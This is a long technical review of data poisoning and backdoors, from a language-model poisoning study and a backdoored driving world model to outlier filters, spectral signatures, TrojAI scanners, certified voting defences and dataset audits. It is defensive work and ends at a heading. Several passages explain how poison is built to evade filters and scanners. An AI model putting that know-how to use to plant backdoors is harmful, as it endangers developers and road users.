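In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker has to poison a fixed share of a language model's training data, which would make larger collections safer. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do.

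Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 such documents and measured how much less predictable the model's output became when the trigger was present. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

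One hundred documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 created it at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In a separate test, the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

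These results concern language models and simple triggers, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to a camera or LiDAR detector. Carlini and Terzis had already run a similar test on images, training CLIP on between 50,000 and 3 million captioned images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong at every dataset size. With 75, it held steady up to 1 million images and weakened at 2 and 3 million. To save computing time, they measured how similar the features of two patched images were, rather than the attack's success rate. The results suggest that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough only above a threshold, and that dataset size still matters near that threshold.

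*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poisoned share fixed while the dataset grew. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. It should have stayed flat if only the share mattered, but a larger dataset also gives the model more training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of poisoned examples. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of backdoor failed completely when 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The dataset's size did not vary in that test, so the attacks may have failed because there were too few poisoned examples or because their share was too small.

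A mathematical model gives the share a continuing role. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. If α is the size of the shift that the trigger causes in the input, then for small π

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{ with fixed features},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{ with learned features}$$

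Cutting the poisoned share of the training data by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the model can adapt its features to the poison. In small image experiments, networks that learned their features also needed weaker triggers. The theory assumes unlimited training data, so it can't be used to test whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. It implies that a trigger of fixed strength eventually fails as the poisoned share shrinks.

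None of these studies tested a driving detector. If a fixed number of poisoned frames were enough to compromise one, spot checks of a fixed size would become less effective as datasets grew. For example, if 250 frames are poisoned and reviewers open 10,000 at random, they have about a 92 per cent chance of opening at least one poisoned frame in a dataset of one million frames, but only 22 per cent in a dataset of ten million.

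### A driving world model that removes a rider

Generated driving scenes increasingly come from world models, which predict the next frames of a video from the preceding ones. A vehicle can also plan its path from the model's internal forecast. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in such a model by training it to predict that a certain rider disappears.

They used VaViM, an open-source world model, and VaVAM, an action module that turns VaViM's internal features into a planned path. They trained on eight-frame sequences from nuScenes, and the model learned to predict the last four frames of each sequence from the first four. In the poisoned sequences, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. Since the original footage had no rider, the model learned to continue the scene with an empty road.

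The frames the model learns to predict are therefore genuine. A reviewer who checks only those frames will find nothing wrong, but one who plays all eight frames in order will see the rider vanish. That may not look suspicious, because a real oncoming rider also leaves the picture when passing the car. The LiDAR scans that nuScenes recorded at the same moments would be a better check, since they don't contain the inserted rider.

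The researchers fine-tuned the world model on data in which 2.5 or 5 per cent of the sequences were poisoned, or about 850 or 1,700 sequences per pass through the data. They then froze it and trained the action module on real, unaltered vehicle paths. The table gives the results for cases where the rider was visible in all four input frames.

| World model | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Planned path continues ahead | Both |
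|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poison | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poison | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The action module therefore received a false forecast, although nobody had altered its own training data. Results from the unpoisoned model give some independent support for this explanation. That model also sometimes lost the rider and, judging from the figures in the table, its planned path then continued ahead in about two thirds of cases, compared with 6 per cent when the rider remained.

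Ordinary quality checks would not have exposed the backdoor. On scenes without the rider, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one on both the realism of the predicted frames and the accuracy of the planned path. With 5 per cent poison, the complete failure also occurred with similar objects, for 24.6 per cent of riders in blue and 31.4 per cent of yellow bicycles. Shuai and colleagues regard these rates as evidence that the trigger is specific. The rates are still high enough for tests with ordinary cyclists to raise suspicion, although the paper gives none for the same objects with an unpoisoned model.

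The tests examined only the planned path and did not let it move a vehicle, so they measured no collisions or late braking. A path counted as continuing if its end point lay at least 1.0 ahead, presumably in metres, but a car that brakes normally could also travel that far. The number of test scenes is also unclear. One table lists 28 test sequences for the 5 per cent setting, but no whole number out of 28 gives the reported 92.5 per cent.

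World models can also generate training scenes for other models. A backdoored world model might produce videos in which yellow riders vanish, and a detector or planner trained on those videos could learn the same error. Shuai and colleagues did not test this. The world model would pass on the error only if someone started it from a scene that contained the trigger.

### Recorded incidents

No public report describes a production vehicle that failed because someone had poisoned its training data. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because carmakers rarely publish their training data and a backdoor that worked once would look much like any other perception error. The closest public cases are experiments, such as one in which Han and colleagues made a test vehicle steer into roadside trees.

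Outside driving, attackers have tried to mislead deployed systems that learn from users. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by marking masses of spam as legitimate mail. This resembles the pseudospam attack that Nelson had tested in his thesis. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had uploaded many automatically altered copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service whose samples help security companies build detectors. Some of the copies could not run. The uploads could have distorted a detector trained on them, but the finding does not show that this happened.

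The chatbot Tay is a well-known but uncertain example of data poisoning. Microsoft took it off Twitter in March 2016, within a day of its release, after users got it to post racist messages. In some cases they had told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but did not explain how much of the behaviour Tay had learned.

Artists have openly tried to spoil training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) cites a protest on the art site ArtStation, where users uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to taint the data of future image generators, as proof that such attacks are no longer theoretical. The protest establishes a motive, but a visible slogan is easy to filter out, and nobody has shown that it changed a model. Nightshade, a more serious tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, makes faint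 changes to a picture so that a generator trained on many such pictures associates a word with the wrong subject. The number of downloads shows that many artists want to resist scraping, but not whether the tool has damaged any commercial generator.

Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison image collections. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, they found one such domain among those with more than ten pictures, and its new owner used it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million pictures had changed, so they could inspect only a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. None appeared malicious. The search covered only these two collections and would have missed an attack on a small domain.

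### How much access attackers really have

The small number of recorded incidents supports researchers who think the literature overstates the danger. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks with the answers of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Each attack was possible in some companies, but research papers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available in practice. Cinà and colleagues have made related criticisms, including that poisoning research relies on attackers who control a large share of the data.

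The criticism fits some of the driving experiments well. DBALD requires the attacker to know the victim's lane detector and to poison 10 per cent of its images. Shuai and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert about 1,700 edited sequences into each pass through a developer's fine-tuning data. Such an attacker is probably an insider or a supplier, and may have easier ways to do harm.

It fits split-view poisoning less well. Carlini and colleagues agree that earlier papers mostly ignored how poison gets into a dataset, and they set out to fill that gap. Their attacker has no inside knowledge and spends 60 dollars, but has little control over a vehicle. The attacker cannot know whether a carmaker will use an encoder trained on that collection, or whether the backdoor will survive retraining on driving images. Testing this would mean following poisoned web pictures through an encoder or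 automatic annotator into a finished driving detector, which none of these studies did.

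## Filters, model scans and guarantees against poison

Developers who cannot rule out poison in their data can try to remove it before training, scan the finished model for a backdoor, or train in a way that limits the effect of a few examples. Reject On Negative Impact, the defence built for SpamBayes, judged each message by retraining the spam filter, which is too slow for a large network. Many later defences filter the data by how far each example lies from the others in its class.

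### How much damage can pass through a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimated the worst damage that any attacker could do to a linear SVM behind such a filter. Their filter combines two tests. The sphere test rejects an example that lies too far from the average of its class. The slab test measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, because differences in that direction matter most for telling the classes apart. An example *x* with label *y* stays in the training set if

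$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert\le r_y\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|(x-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big|\le s_y$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average of its own class, $\mu_{-y}$ the average of the other class, and $r_y$ and $s_y$ are the limits.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all possible examples that pass both tests. The attacker adds ε*n* points to *n* clean ones, and only poison inside $\mathcal{F}$ reaches the training. Against a fixed model θ, the attacker does best by putting all the poison at the one position in $\mathcal{F}$ where the loss is highest. The loss is then

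$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Training picks the model with the lowest loss on the data it receives, so no attack can force that loss above the lowest value of *U*. A program finds this value by repeatedly searching for the most harmful point against the current model, then adjusting the model to reduce the loss on that point. The points it collects form a real attack, so the researchers can compare this upper limit with what an attacker can achieve.

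The ceiling on training loss applies to test performance only if the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and if the filter discards no important clean examples. It also requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. Calculating it requires the clean data, which a developer who suspects poison does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a way to assess a filter at the design stage.

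They tried it on handwritten 1s and 7s (13,007 training images), on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish that a neural network had converted into features, and on 25,000 IMDB reviews. The table gives the share of test examples that the SVM misclassified. Here the amount of poison is a percentage of the clean data, so 30 per cent means about 3,900 extra images in the digit set.

| Dataset | Poison | Error without poison | Filter using the true class averages | Filter using averages of the poisoned data |
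|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | not reported |

With the true averages, the filter protected both image datasets well, and the calculated ceilings were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the dogs and fish. The reviews were much easier to attack. They have 89,527 features, one for each word, and most of these words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so the attacker can change many features without moving an example past the filter's limits.

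### A filter fitted to poisoned data

The true averages of a dataset that may contain poison are unknown, so a real filter has to estimate them from the same data. The last column of the table shows how much this can weaken the filter.

Suppose the honest labels in the toy lane model are all 0 metres and a filter rejects any label more than 2 metres from the average. If 3 of 100 labels are false, they shift the average enough that the attacker can place them at 2.06 metres instead of 2. If 30 are false, the attacker can place them at 2.86 metres. With more than one dimension the attacker gains more, because moving the class averages also turns the direction along which the slab test measures distance. In the attack on the digits, this let through poison that lay far outside the original limits. With up to 5 per cent poison, however, the averages moved so little that the filter still protected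 the digits.

With a small set of trusted examples, a filter could use averages that the attacker cannot change. Those examples would not have protected the IMDB classifier, whose error nearly doubled even though its filter used the true averages.

### Poison that does not stand out

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then designed and tested attacks against the five commonly used filters in the table. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of every class.

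| Filter | What it removes | How the poison gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Examples far from their class average | The attacker keeps the poison within the limit |
| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line between the classes | The attacker keeps the poison within the limit |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustered poison gives the model a reason to fit it |
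| SVD | Examples outside the few directions that account for most of the data | A cluster can add its own direction to those few |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Clustered poison has close neighbours |

Koh and colleagues added 3 per cent poison to the training data of a linear SVM, about 124 emails for the Enron spam data and 750 reviews for IMDB. Error rose from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB, whichever filter the defender used. The filters stopped all the older attacks the team tried, because the designers of those attacks had not taken filters into account.

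Clustering the poison need not weaken an attack, even though the attacker can no longer spread it out. Koh and colleagues proved that for an SVM or logistic regression with two classes and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, poison at two positions, one in each class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could produce. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

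In one of their attacks, the attacker first chooses the parameters that training should produce. These decoy parameters make many errors on test data but fit the clean training data fairly well. Training ends where the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out, so the attacker looks for poison whose pull cancels that of the clean data at the decoy parameters. The attacker can also require the poison to have a low loss at those parameters, which defeats a defender who discards points that the trained model fits badly. Stronger regularisation, the penalty on large parameters, can help the attacker. It limits the influence of any single point, but it also makes the model less able to fit a few poisoned points separately without changing the rest of its boundary.

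These attackers know the clean training set, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Their attacks also leave traces that an automatic filter misses, since a poisoned review is a list of words that may not form a sentence. Filters may therefore still be useful against careless poison or honest mistakes, but a clean report from an outlier filter is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

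Outlier filters have similar trouble with deep networks. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced gradient matching, tested one on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 of the training images (4 per cent) poisoned. The filter removed 500 images, of which an average of 248 over six runs were poisoned. Removing 500 at random would have caught 200, which is consistent with the filter being applied to a single class of 5,000 images. About 1,750 poisoned images remained after filtering.

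### Spectral signatures

A filter can do better if it compares what a network has learned about the examples. To classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, a backdoored network has to respond strongly to the sticker, and that response should show in its features. The method known as spectral signatures looks for it. The developer first trains a network on the suspect data, then takes the features $h_i$ of every example in one class and subtracts their average $\bar h$. The next step is to find the direction *v* in which the centred features vary most:

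$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_i\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2,\qquad s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores $s_i$, usually somewhat more than the suspected number of poisoned examples, and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose the class "speed limit" has 1,000 images, 50 of which are stop signs with stickers, and one feature is 10 for images with a sticker and 0 for the rest. The feature's average is then 0.5. If that feature gives the direction of greatest variance, and each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, clean images score 0.25 and poisoned ones 90.25, so the two groups are easy to separate.

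The method fails when some natural difference within the class varies more than the poison does. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the poison shifts the features by a distance Δ, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in its direction. Let σ² be the largest natural variance, and suppose that clean examples hardly vary in the direction of the shift. The poison then determines *v* only if

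$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta^2>\sigma^2$$

Δ has to exceed about 4.6σ with 5 per cent poison and about 14σ with 0.5 per cent. Below these thresholds, *v* may describe the difference between day and night, and the filter will then remove night scenes, which the developer most needs to keep. Clean-label poison makes filtering harder because it belongs to the class it is labelled as, so the network may need only a small shift to learn from it.

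Parsons and Li argue that spectral signatures and activation clustering, a related method that sorts features into groups, would probably miss their poisoned LiDAR scans. The cluster of added points shares its scan with many ordinary objects, so features that summarise the scan or even the car mix the trigger with a lot of normal structure. With many boxes per scan, it is also unclear which features should represent one training example. The poisoned cars may also be too few to stand out. If the training scans contained 10,000 cars, the 16 that Parsons and Li altered would have to shift the features by about 25σ to dominate. They did not run either method, so the argument is untested.

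### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Many developers receive a finished model and never see its training data. They can still search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, takes some clean images *x* and looks, for each class *t*, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all of them to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

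The mask *m* selects the pixels to replace, *p* supplies their new colours, and the last term penalises large masks. Making the model classify arbitrary signs as speed limit signs normally takes a large patch. If the model has a backdoor, a patch the size of the sticker may be enough, so a class with an unusually small mask is suspicious.

Much of the evidence on such scans comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's final assessment. In each round, research teams submitted software to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run it on models the teams had not seen. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored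 model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best scanners that used trigger reconstruction scored between 0.91 and 0.93.

Teams also tried weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. This was much faster and worked best on small models, provided the team had a reference set of similar models. It was less accurate on large networks. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

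Many of the false alarms came from shortcuts that clean models had learned from honest data. If a network learns to associate cows with grass, for example, a reconstruction will find a small pattern that works much like a planted trigger. One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, checks whether the reconstructed pattern uses the same features that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses it if so. Attackers can also make the search harder with GRASP, a method that researchers in the programme developed. It trains the backdoor so that the model's output changes less abruptly around the trigger, which removes the gradients that the search follows.

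A scan may also flag a model without revealing what activates the backdoor. In a 2024 competition, researchers reconstructed triggers from a network with known backdoors and asked 100 people to pick each trigger from eight options. With FEUD, a method from the programme, 92 per cent identified a clownfish patch and 85 per cent a real fork, but only 3 per cent identified an apple and 5 per cent a wood-grain texture spread over the whole picture. To search a dataset for the poisoned images, a developer would need a recognisable trigger.

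### What changed for object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so Neural Cleanse can run one search per class. An object detector computes many candidate boxes, each with its own class scores, and discards most of them. An attacker may target only one kind of object, so the scanner has to check pairs of classes, such as pedestrian to car. Ten classes give 90 pairs, and for each pair the scanner has to determine which boxes should change. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average.

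ODSCAN, which a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed for these rounds, cuts the search down in stages:

1. It uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. It places a trial patch near objects of the first class and adjusts it briefly to push all the boxes towards the second.
3. It keeps the boxes whose confidence in the second class has risen most and continues with those, repeating the selection as the patch improves.
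4. It tests the final patch on images and flags the model if the patch works often enough and with enough confidence.

The patch has to be a polygon, because a physical attacker can attach a patch to an object but cannot easily alter a whole scene. The last step is easy to get wrong, because a patch optimised against a clean detector can succeed more than half the time.

ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds to scan each model. It averaged 94 per cent accuracy on 594 object detectors, 290 of them backdoored, compared with 61 per cent for six scanners adapted from image classification. The team's best AUC was 0.96 in the 2022 object-detection round and 0.93 in the 2023 round, which had more varied datasets and network designs.

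These are good results, but nearly half of the test models contained backdoors. If only one in 1,000 downloaded detectors were poisoned, a scanner that misclassified 6 per cent of clean models and 6 per cent of poisoned ones would flag about 60 clean models and probably the poisoned one. The polygon also represents a sticker better than it represents an arrangement of objects, such as the two traffic cones. A search for changes of class might miss a backdoor that only shrinks bounding boxes, as BadFusion does. TrojAI covered images, text, game-playing agents and security software, so its scores don't directly measure how well scanners work on LiDAR or lane detectors.

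Most of the programme's test models also had backdoors that worked nearly every time, whereas physical triggers on real roads have been less reliable. Reese and colleagues report that with weaker backdoors in language models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05 in a question-answering task. In a later task, four scanners had ranked every model correctly, but the worst of them did no better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, but the drop is large.

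### Removing a backdoor and testing inputs

A developer who finds a backdoor may want to keep the model. Fine-pruning, which failed to remove the cone backdoor from a lane detector, assumes that the trigger relies on neurons that clean images hardly activate. TrojAI measured such repairs with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

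ASR is the attack success rate, and a perfect repair scores 1. For a clean model, the score uses only the second factor. The table compares simple weight pruning with two versions of PSMA, a network trained to recognise triggered inputs from the activations they cause. One version rejects these inputs, and the other corrects the activations so that the model can still answer. All three were entries in a 2024 image-classification round.

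| Method | Attack success after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, refusing inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning left clean models with 51 per cent accuracy, so developers cannot safely use it as a precaution. PSMA did much better, although Reese and colleagues give its best fidelity as 0.94 elsewhere in the report. Its designers trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few carmakers have such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. Existing repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that they have eliminated it.

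STRIP leaves the model alone and tests each input by blending it with other images. When an ordinary stop sign is blended in turn with a tree, a lorry and a house, the model's predictions should be uncertain and change between blends. If the prediction stays "speed limit" throughout, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the picture. STRIP computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities for each blend and rejects inputs whose average entropy is too low.

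Blending two road scenes gives an object detector two sets of real objects to find, so a single entropy value for the whole image means little. The test has to work on individual boxes, and the paper that introduced the image attack BadDet also introduced a runtime defence for detectors, called Detector Cleanse. Other tests map which pixels most influenced the model's output. Reese and colleagues warn that these maps may not help with object detection either, because the triggers usually do not stand out in them.

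A vehicle could clean each LiDAR scan before the detector processes it. Parsons and Li point out that the available methods come from research on single objects with a few thousand points, whereas a driving scene has around 100,000. Simple geometric changes such as rotation need no retraining and have helped against other attacks, but they offer little protection once the attacker knows which change to expect.

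### A guarantee from 100 separate models

Every defence so far leaves open whether a better attacker could get past it. Certified defences are meant to settle this with a proof. Deep Partition Aggregation obtains one by keeping each poisoned example out of most of the training.

The developer computes a hash of each example and uses it to assign the example to one of, say, 100 parts. Since the hash depends only on the example, adding an example to the dataset does not move any of the others. The developer then trains a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed so that the same part always produces the same model. All 100 models vote on the label of each image to be classified.

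Suppose 71 models vote "stop", 20 vote "speed limit" and 9 vote for other signs. An attacker who adds one poisoned example changes one part and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 51 votes by two. After 25 such changes the vote is 46 to 45, and "stop" still wins. A twenty-sixth could reverse it. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, and leaving ties aside, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

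$$\Big\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, so it covers both clean-label and dirty-label attacks. It works for deep networks because it treats each model as a black box. However, altering an existing image can change its hash and move it to another part, which affects two models and counts as two changes. The guarantee then falls from 25 to 12, unless the developer assigns images by a fixed number that the attacker cannot change.

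Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only 1 per cent of it. TuSimple's 3,626 training images would leave about 36 for each lane detector. A fleet's dataset of a million frames would leave 10,000, which is more workable, but the models would still do worse on rare scenes. If the dataset contained 50 pictures of an unusual sign, at least half of the models would never train on one. Using fewer parts would give each model more data but weaken the guarantee, which can never cover more poisoned frames than half the number of parts. Withstanding 250 poisoned frames would take more than 500 parts, even if all the models agreed. The vehicle would also have to run every model on each camera image.

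The guarantee also depends on the parts being independent. If all 100 models start from the same downloaded weights, a backdoor in those weights can affect every vote. So can a poisoned annotation model that drafted all the labels. In driving data, a strange object at the roadside appears in many consecutive frames, and assigning each frame to a part by its hash would spread those frames over many parts. Assigning whole recordings to parts would keep the frames together, so one poisoned drive could affect only one model.

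### Why votes do not certify boxes and lanes

Counting votes is simple when the models choose from a fixed list of signs, but detectors rarely return exactly the same box. If 71 models report a pedestrian, their boxes may all differ slightly in position and size, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which boxes refer to the same person. A vote could then certify that some pedestrian is present in a given area, but not the size of the box, which BadFusion changes, or the distance to the person.

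When the models predict the position of a lane line, averaging their outputs gives no useful guarantee, because one extreme output can shift the average a long way, as in the toy lane model. The median is safer. If an attacker controls 25 of the 100 models, the median must still fall between the 25th and 75th of the original positions, sorted from left to right. On a straight road, where unpoisoned models agree to within a few centimetres, this range is narrow. At a motorway exit, 40 models might place the line along the exit and 60 along the main road, and the range would then include both.

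## Checking a vehicle perception dataset before training

Voting cannot certify a detector's boxes or lane lines, and outlier filters miss poison that resembles clean data. Developers of perception models therefore depend heavily on checking the data before training. The case below is invented but realistic enough to show what each check can find and how it fails.

A carmaker wants to train an object detector and a lane detector on one million frames. Each frame is a camera image with the LiDAR scan taken at the same moment, and the frames come in 20-second clips, 25,000 in total, with 40 frames each. The carmaker's fleet recorded 950,000 of the frames. Vendor A annotated 500,000 of these and vendor B annotated the other 450,000, both by correcting drafts from the carmaker's own annotation model. The remaining 50,000 frames come from a public dataset and were already annotated.

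### Who can write to the data, and what arrived

The carmaker starts by listing everyone, and every program, that can change a frame or an annotation. The list includes the upload software, the filters that select clips, the annotation model, both vendors and their subcontractors, the publisher of the public dataset, the website that hosts the copy, and the carmaker's own engineers. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a study of models that identify vehicles by sound, Dahme (2025) adds files that are easy to overlook, such as those that assign examples to training or testing. Someone who edits one of these files can remove most examples of a class from training without changing an image or a label.

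The list also helps the carmaker judge later checks. It shows, for example, that both vendors start from the same drafts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a draft was right. But the list will be incomplete if a vendor passes work to a firm the carmaker doesn't know about, and it can't include a stranger who leaves an odd object beside the road.

Next, the carmaker hashes every file on receipt. Dahme combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces a whole dataset to one short code. Adapted to driving data, each frame *i* gets the code

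$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{id}_i\,\Vert\,y_i\,\Vert\,h_i^{\text{image}}\,\Vert\,h_i^{\text{scan}}\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the annotation, the two *h* terms are the hashes of the image and the scan, and ∥ means that the program joins the items together. The program then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains, called the root. Changing one label changes the root. The carmaker signs the root, and the training program recalculates it and stops if the two differ. To prove that one frame belongs to a signed set of a million, the program needs only about 20 other hashes.

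Dahme recommends a type of signature that should resist quantum computers, because a dataset's records may need to stay trustworthy for a decade or more. He also suggests publishing the root in a log that nobody can rewrite.

The carmaker needs to hash the fleet's frames before sending them to the vendors, who should return only annotations. If an image comes back with a different hash, someone has altered it, perhaps by pasting in two traffic cones. The carmaker also keeps every version of each annotation, with the date and the person or program that changed it. These provenance records let the carmaker trace a bad label later and help it meet legal duties.

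A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone hashed it. Dahme concludes that signed files and similar cryptographic records are the only reliable defence against the attacks he studied. But his threat model includes a compromised annotation vendor, which could sign false labels before delivering them. The signature would help the carmaker trace the labels, but it would not prevent the attack.

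### Duplicates

Copies of a frame give it more influence on the model, and a copy in both the training and test sets makes the test too easy. The carmaker therefore searches for nearly identical frames as well as exact copies, since a little random noise is enough to make an exact comparison miss a copy. If two nearly identical frames have different annotations, a reviewer should see both, because deleting one automatically might leave the poisoned copy in the dataset.

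This check has to allow for ordinary repetition. A car waiting at a red light records 40 almost identical frames. The carmaker can leave the extra frames out of training but keep them in storage, because later checks need the complete clip.

A search for repeated parts of frames might also find some triggers. In Mirage, the LiDAR attack by Parsons and Li, the attacker adds the same cluster of points to all 16 poisoned scans, rotating it to match each car's heading and shifting the points by a few millimetres. Software could look for the same compact shape on many different cars. Parsons and Li do not discuss such a search, and an attacker could respond by varying the cluster.

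### How many frames to relabel

Independent relabelling is the most direct way to find false labels. The carmaker picks frames at random and has trusted staff annotate them again. Suppose *k* of the *N* frames are bad, the staff open *n* frames, and they recognise a bad frame with probability *r*. The chance that they find at least one is about

$$P\approx 1-\Big(1-\frac{rn}{N}\Big)^{k}$$

The table assumes that the staff recognise every bad frame they open, so that *r* is 1.

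| Bad frames | Frames in the dataset | Frames checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,626 | 100 | 43% |
| 20 | 3,626 | 500 | 95% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 95% |
| 16 | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 18% |
| 16 | 1,000,000 | 171,000 | 95% |

The first two rows use the smallest number of poisoned images that Han and colleagues tested in their lane attack. The figure of 250 comes from the experiments on language models. The last two rows use the 16 scans of Mirage, in a much larger dataset than the one Parsons and Li tested.

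If the staff recognise only half of the bad frames they open (*r* = 0.5), they need to check 24,000 frames instead of 12,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250. If the poison has correct labels, *r* may be close to zero, and then no sample is large enough. The carmaker can estimate *r* by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the staff report. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to see than real poison.

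The frames should also come from many different clips. If all 250 bad frames came from seven clips, staff who reviewed 300 complete clips would still open 12,000 frames, but their chance of opening a bad one would fall from 95 to about 8 per cent. Complete clips are still useful for other checks, such as noticing an object that suddenly vanishes.

Relabelling is slow. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) timed the relabelling of pedestrians in KITTI. Drawing a box took about 44 seconds, and having eleven people answer whether it contained a pedestrian took another 38 seconds in total. If the carmaker's frames contain 8 or 9 objects each, drawing new boxes for 12,000 frames at that rate would take about 1,250 hours. The researchers warn that careless relabelling can add more errors than it removes.

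The staff should not see the vendors' labels while they work. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators who saw a suggested class with annotators who saw none. The suggestion raised average support for the suggested class by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and by 6 points in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but had no such effect in KITTI.

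### Honest mistakes in driving datasets

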